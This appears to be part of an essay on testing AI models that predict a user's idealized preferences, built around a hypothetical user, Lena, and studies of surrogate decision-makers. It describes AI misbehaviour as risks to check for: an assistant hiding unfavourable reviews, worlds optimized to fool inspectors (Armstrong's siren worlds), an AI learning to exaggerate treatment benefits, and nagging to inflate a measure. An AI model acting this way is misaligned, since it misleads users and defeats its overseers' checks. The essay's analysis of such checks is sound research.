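Hindsight exposed mistakes most reliably when people learned a fact from a source the AI didn't control and the fact concerned something they already wanted. The shoppers knew they needed 8K resolution, and the researchers told them the television didn't have it. The colleague's email about the repealed policy worked the same way. By this standard, Lena would probably discover her assistant had been wrong about the firm if half her team left in the first year.

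People who learn the facts may still misjudge advice if they don't connect the two. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true, with optional advice in eight styles. People learned whether their answer was right after each claim, and they rated each style after five claims. Direct answers and step-by-step explanations were associated with the largest gains in accuracy, but people gave the highest ratings to a style that offered plausible, loosely related context. Each style came with its own five claims, so some of the differences in accuracy may be due to the claims.

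The shoppers had a much easier task, because they had asked one chatbot about one feature and then learned whether the product had it. Sabouri and colleagues' participants had to work out how much the advice had helped from a handful of right and wrong answers, and they also cared about how long the advice took to read. Lena's task is harder still, because she has thousands of experiences during her two years abroad, most of them unrelated to anything the assistant said.

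Hindsight didn't reveal mistakes when people never learned the missing fact, as with the cheaper dishwasher. It did little for people who used false beliefs to explain away whatever happened to them. It is also badly suited to detecting effects like those of sycophancy, which may be too small or gradual for anyone to notice in their own life. Lena might never blame an assistant for failing to mention an equally interesting job in her own city unless somebody told her about the job.

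None of these studies tested a model of anyone's idealized preferences. Liang and colleagues could identify mistaken approval only because they had decided in advance what the shoppers wanted. In the studies of real conversations, nobody knew what the users would have wanted if fully informed, so a lower rating might mean that a user had recognized bad advice or that good advice was hard to follow. The shopping experiments give developers a good reason to collect hindsight feedback on whether an assistant told people the truth. They give much less reason to trust that feedback on whether Lena should have moved, because there is no known right answer to check it against.

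## Other checks an idealized model could be held to

Lena's developers could test the model before she decides, instead of just waiting two years for her approval. After she moves, they could also collect other kinds of evidence. None of these checks would let anyone observe her idealized preferences directly, but a check can add evidence beyond her later endorsement if it fails for different reasons than her endorsement would.

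| Check | What the developers would do | Weakness it shares with later endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Ask Lena which kinds of influence she accepts | She may lack facts that would change her answer |
| Preview with a veto | Show her the predicted life and let her refuse it | The assistant can make that life look good |
| Held-out judgments | See whether the model predicts careful answers it hasn't seen | The assistant may have shaped those answers |
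| Approval of the reasoning | Show her the evidence behind the prediction | People accept plausible reasons |
| Repeated neutral questions | Have an outsider ask her at fixed dates | She has still adapted, and has lived only one life |
| Reversal offer | Let her go back at little cost | New habits and attachments hold her in place |
| Randomized comparison | Compare people the AI steered with people it didn't | If it measures approval, it measures false endorsement too |
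| Independent measures | Record facts about her life | A good result may not be what she would have wanted |

### Consent to a kind of influence

Before the assistant advises her, Lena could say which kinds of influence she accepts. She might welcome reminders of what she has written and arguments against her first reaction, but refuse selective information and messages timed for when she is tired. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls this "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals. The paper contrasts it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals.

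Checking whether someone consented beforehand can expose a fault that their later endorsement hides. If Lena never agreed to selective information, the assistant wronged her by leaving out the reviews about staff turnover, however happy she is now. If she is asked before the move, her answer can't be a result of it, as later consent could be. Her answer could still be a result of months of friendly conversation with the assistant, so somebody else should ask her.

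Lena's consent doesn't show that the model is right, because an assistant could keep to every term she agreed to and still misjudge her. People also struggle to foresee what they are agreeing to. Medicine has long seen this with advance directives, which state what treatment people would want if they could no longer decide. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people never write one, and the directives that exist often don't fit the situation that arises. Lena might likewise ask her assistant to push her to be braver while thinking of public speaking, not of leaving her father.

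Yudkowsky advises people helping a friend not to extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. This limit would protect Lena, but it would fail Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. The terms of consent therefore have to specify whether the person can withdraw it immediately.

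### A preview with a veto

Yudkowsky also considered letting someone look at the future an AI had planned before the AI carried it out. This "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would return a single bit, 1 for go or 0 for stop. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the judge refused.

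Such drastic secrecy is meant to remove a temptation, since anyone who could see and adjust the plan would be tempted to substitute their own wishes. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build an AI to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes, look at its plan and are horrified that it includes no glorious deaths in combat. But if they refuse on principle to look, an error in their design could turn their world into paperclips.

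Limiting the judge to a yes or no makes meddling less tempting, but the judge can still be wrong. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Lena might likewise veto her life abroad after seeing herself cheerfully miss a Sunday call to her father, although an informed Lena would accept that life. A veto is more useful for stopping an obvious disaster than for detecting a subtle error in the model.

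Stuart Armstrong raises the opposite worry in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, that a terrible future may pass. He imagines an evil AI that can only choose which possible worlds to show people. It designs a *siren world*, which seems irresistibly attractive but hides dreadful suffering somewhere too complicated for the inspectors to find. Siren worlds exist among the possible worlds even without the evil AI, so a wide enough search for whatever best passes inspection may find one. It may also find a *marketing world*, which hides no deliberate evil but is optimized entirely to impress the inspectors. Really happy people don't spend their days proving it to an imaginary observer, so a world of puppets could easily look happier than theirs.

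Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. People could pick at random among futures that look acceptable, or limit themselves to 25 yes-or-no decisions. Those decisions allow about 33 million possible futures, probably too few to include a marketing world unless one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that optimises for passing inspection. But a narrower search may also miss the best futures.

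Lena's assistant could write thousands of descriptions of her second year abroad and show her the one she would find most appealing, without saying anything false. It would be safer to have an outsider choose a few ordinary weeks from the diaries of people who made similar moves, and a few from the diaries of people who stayed. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments had the same advantage, because the chatbot didn't write the simulated outcomes.

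Repeated attempts also make a check less reliable. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen tries to define humanity's extrapolated wishes, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose each bad plan independently has a 5% chance of getting past Lena. If the assistant shows her 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The arguments for and against previews are thought experiments like these, so nobody knows how often real people would be fooled.

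### Predicting judgments the model hasn't seen

The developers could also hold back some of Lena's considered answers and see whether the model predicts them. Hospital researchers have tested *surrogates* this way for decades. Surrogates are relatives whom doctors often ask to decide as a patient would have when the patient can't make a decision. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this practice into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Testing accuracy helps answer only the counterfactual question.

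Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they describe hypothetical situations to patients well enough to answer. For example, they ask whether a patient would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped while they were in a coma after a stroke, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. The surrogate, questioned separately, predicts the patient's answer. Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

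Other evidence about discussion is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. But *I Wish I Knew* cites research on couples, which found that planning for future care didn't predict how well people knew their partner's preferences.

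A figure such as 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate predictions would be if they ignored the individual. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule based on American opinion surveys. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. In the situations it covered, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%, so knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over knowing what most Americans want.

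*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs, shows that a high score can be misleading. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. *Kappa*, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance, was 0.18 for this question and −0.02 for another about joining a clinical trial. A model of Lena could similarly score well by predicting that she wants what most people want.

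*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed survey-based predictor in 2014, which would use characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics replied that a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on what similar people want. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalized version, the P4, which would train a language model on the patient's own writing and records. The P4 is very similar to Lena's assistant. Nobody has finished testing a full P4, but a simpler prototype, developed by a team that included two critics of the idea, reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is similar to surrogates' accuracy, and it should likewise be compared with the accuracy of a rule that ignores the individual.

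Held-out answers avoid several faults of later endorsement, because the person hasn't yet lived with the outcome. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers can't settle what they would have said before, since the illness or treatment may have changed them. But to test an idealized model, developers need answers that people give after getting the facts and thinking them over, because a quick answer to a hypothetical question isn't an idealized preference either.

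Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to obtain such answers through conversation. In their first experiment, 21 people watched a simulated agent gather apples near other agents' orchards and said whether it was behaving respectfully. A language model guessed which features they were judging by, suggested others, and asked for their response. The participants then judged 50 scenes, some of which were used for testing. A model given the whole conversation predicted their judgments with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective exchange. In a second experiment, nine people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and the accuracies were 65% and 53%. But on those dilemmas, small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's answers reached 79%.

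Several participants also revised their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions, and only then judged the test scenes. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from steering people towards features already in the model. Blair and colleagues treat the revisions as a benefit of reflection, and they may be right, but their comparison can't separate better understanding from influence. The developers could separate the two by having a neutral person lead the reflection for half the users and checking whether the model predicts those users' answers equally well.

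### Whether the reasoning holds up

A model can predict correctly for a bad reason. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) imagines a P4 that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. The P4 applies this pattern to a patient and happens to be right, but nothing the patient valued supports the prediction.

Marchegiani thinks personalized predictors face a dilemma. If a patient's records contain relevant statements, the family can read them. If the records contain none, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people and may still sound like the patient. She would instead use AI to find the patient's own statements and show them word for word, with their dates and context.

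Her dilemma seems overstated, since many weak signs can together support a prediction even if none of them states a preference. Lena never wrote that she would take the job, but years of messages about being bored at work are some evidence. Marchegiani's alternative still suits Lena well, because Lena can read the messages and object, for example, that one was a joke or that she wrote another on the worst day of the year. If the assistant also had to list what it had left out, Lena might discover the missing reviews before signing the contract.

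Lena's approval of the reasoning could still be misleading. As Marchegiani explains, training spreads the patient's data throughout a model's parameters, so nobody can tell from an answer which records produced it. The reasons the assistant gives may not be the ones that determined its prediction. People are also poor at rejecting plausible reasons, as Wu found when participants justified choices they hadn't made. The developers could test for this by showing each user five explanations with the identifying details removed, one written from that user's data and four from other people's. If users pick their own no more than one time in five, their approval of the reasoning is worth very little.

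### Asking again and offering a way back

After Lena moves, a neutral interviewer who doesn't know the prediction could ask for her verdict at six months, one year and two years. This would show whether her verdict depended on one good week or on a wish to please the assistant. Several dates are better than one, since patients' approval in the European hospital study changed over time. But if she gives the same answer each time, that may only be because she adapted early.

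The developers could also apply Elster's test for adaptation by finding her a comparable job at home and paying for the move. This tests what she does as well as what she says. The offer should last only a couple of weeks, long enough for her to think about it, because people can become less satisfied when options stay open, as happened in the reversibility experiments.

In Liang and colleagues' shopping trial, buyers' decisions to keep or return a product showed a difference between the chatbots that didn't appear in their first ratings. Moving back to another country is a much bigger step than returning a product. Lena might stay out of inertia, or because of her daughter, and either would make the model look better than it is.

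For smaller decisions, developers can measure the inertia. Suppose an assistant has signed people up for a weekly class. It could tell half of them that their enrollment will end unless they renew, and the other half that it will continue unless they cancel. If 40% continue in the first group and 90% in the second, many people are doing whatever takes no effort, and the 90% is a poor measure of how many want the class.

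### Comparison with people the AI didn't steer

A randomized trial can show what the assistant's influence does, because the people it didn't steer are otherwise similar. The easiest version to run tests later approval. The developers could switch off the assistant's cheerful reminders for a random half of the users who moved abroad. If the users who still get the reminders approve more often but live much the same lives, the reminders are inflating approval.

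Testing the advice is harder. Suppose that everyone in a trial has a job offer like Lena's, and the model predicts that they would all go if informed. Half of them, chosen at random, get advice to go, while the others get the same facts with no recommendation. In the first group 70% go, and in the second 50% do. Two years later, average life satisfaction is 7.1 out of 10 in the first group and 7.0 in the second. If the advice affects satisfaction only by changing who goes, the 0.1-point difference comes from the 20% who went because of it, and they gained about half a point on average (0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5). These figures are invented, but they show why such trials need to be large. If individual scores typically vary by two points around the average, the developers would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.1-point difference.

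Moving abroad might be good for nearly everybody, so even a clear gain wouldn't show that the model captures differences between individuals. The developers would have to run the same trial with people the model predicts would prefer to stay. If those people gain just as much from moving, the model has failed to identify who should go.

Khambatta and colleagues tested a simpler idea in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They built systems that recommended content based on either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones, and compared the effects on 6,488 people. Those who got recommendations based on their ideal preferences clicked somewhat less, but were more likely to feel better off and to think their time was well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to use it again.

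This is good evidence that a system can serve people's ideals better by not simply maximising clicks. But the ideals were people's own, so the trial didn't test whether an AI can work out what people would want with more information. The evidence of benefits also came from people's reports about their experience. Someone who wishes they read more serious articles may say that reading one was time well spent, whatever they got out of it.

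### Measures that don't depend on approval

Some of the assistant's claims are factual, and the developers can check those without asking anyone how they feel. They can count how many of Lena's colleagues left in her first year, or how often she has visited her father. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue for relying on such measures. They would judge an AI's advice by outcomes that the evaluators register in advance, such as whether a business plan produced a viable business, and not by whether the user liked it. They think the AI should pursue competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law.

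One advantage they claim is that nobody can flatter an outcome. That is true of staff turnover, but an AI may still find bad ways to improve a measure. If the developers count calls to Lena's father, the assistant could nag her into phoning him for two minutes every day. Kazeev and Phan discuss a more troubling case, the beneficial lie. Exaggerating how well a treatment works may help patients stick to it, so an AI rewarded only for their health would learn to exaggerate. They therefore treat honesty as a limit the AI may not break to get a better result. Under that rule, the assistant would have been wrong to hide the reviews even if Lena's career flourished.

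Measures of welfare cover more of what matters to Lena. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, researchers who study flourishing include physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. Several of these measures rely on people's own reports, so moods and shifting standards can affect them, as they can affect approval. Someone also has to decide whether Lena is better off if her work becomes more meaningful but her relationships suffer. An AI that picked one balance for everybody would impose a view of the good life, a danger Laukkonen and colleagues recognise.

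### Who chooses the standard

Someone could object that all these checks bring back the value judgments that asking Lena was supposed to avoid. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that every attempt to correct people's preferences relies on standards from outside those preferences, because the preferences don't determine what counts as full information or which choices to ignore. Even choosing the questions requires a view of what matters, since there are endlessly many possible comparisons. A developer who cares most about family would fill Lena's test with dilemmas about her father, while one who cares most about ambition would ask about work.

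Kazeev and Phan accept that their standards come from a particular tradition, but reply that accuracy is still judged against reality and competence by results, whatever the local population prefers. If people disagree about which result to measure, they say, the user's own goal should decide. This reply works for the claim that the firm is a happy place to work, but not for the question of whether interesting work should outweigh living near an aging father. They deliberately leave such trade-offs open, so their standards can show that the assistant advised Lena badly, but not that it was right about what she would want.

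Edelman and colleagues suggest examining how a person's values change, without deciding in advance which values are best. A new value may improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission. It may also explain when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, respect for the listener can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Lena might say that she used to confuse loyalty with living nearby, and now thinks it means being there when her father needs her. The developers would learn more from that than from "I'm glad", though an assistant that talks to her every day could have given her the idea.

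Doctors and families face a similar disagreement about who should decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a tool that predicts patients' preferences, but a common view was that surrogates should control how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use even a more accurate predictor, because they based decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

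Later endorsement also requires value judgments, since someone has to choose when to ask, what to ask about and whose regret to discount. The best available option is probably to let Lena choose the measures before she leaves, with help from someone who has no stake in the result. This gives her earlier self some authority over her later self, but the choice is at least hers and visible to everyone.

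### A combined check for Lena

Suppose the developers want to test their model's prediction that an informed Lena would take the job, mainly because interesting work matters more to her than living near home. Before she decides, they write down the prediction, the facts an informed Lena would know and the results that would count against the prediction. They give the document to a counsellor who doesn't work for the company. One of the counsellor's colleagues, who hasn't read the prediction, does all the interviews.

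The interviewer first asks Lena which kinds of influence she accepts and which parts of her life she wants to measure. Lena then answers questions about 20 dilemmas. The developers chose dilemmas on which their model disagrees with a rule that predicts what most people like her would say. Each dilemma has two possible answers, so either the model or the rule is right. The developers set the pass mark at 15 because the model would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time if it were guessing.

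Next, Lena learns the facts on the list, including the staff turnover and, with her father's permission, his doctor's opinion. She sees what ordinary weeks are like in both kinds of life, then decides for herself. If she goes, the interviewer returns on the agreed dates and asks separately about her life, the decision and the assistant's influence. After two years, she gets a funded offer to return.

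| Result | What the developers agree it will mean |
|---|---|
| The model gets fewer than 15 dilemmas right | They have no good evidence that it knows Lena better than a general rule does |
| Lena has the facts and chooses to stay | Strong evidence against the prediction, and she stays |
| She likes her life but rejects the decision | Evidence against the prediction |
| She is glad she went, but her work is no more interesting | The model's reason was wrong, even if its prediction was right |
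| She seriously considers the offer to return | Evidence against the prediction, unless an event on an agreed list of exceptions explains it |
| She has a child abroad and is glad she went | Her approval counts for almost nothing either way |
| She used influence she had refused to accept as a reason to complain | The assistant broke its terms, whatever the model predicted |
| In trials, people the model expects to stay gain as much from going | The model can't tell who should go |

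The developers can estimate how much these results should change their confidence in the model. Suppose the model again starts with a 0.6 probability of being right about Lena, and that, once they have the facts, 80% of people choose the job if the model is right about them and 40% do if it is wrong. If Lena chooses to go, the probability rises to 0.75. If she later approves, it rises to 0.79, using the approval rates of 90% and 70% from the earlier example. With the earlier figures for people who received an offer to return, it then rises to 0.87 if she doesn't waver but falls to 0.56 if she does. So if she wavers, the developers should be slightly less confident than when they started, even though she chose the job and said she was glad.

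This calculation assumes that the results are independent once we know whether the model is right, and they may not be. Suppose Lena's father hides from both her and his doctor how badly he is coping. She might then choose the job, approve of her decision and turn down the offer to return, all because she doesn't know how he is doing, and 0.87 would be far too high. To reduce this risk, the interviewer could ask her brother to spend a week with their father before she decides, and another week before the offer to return.
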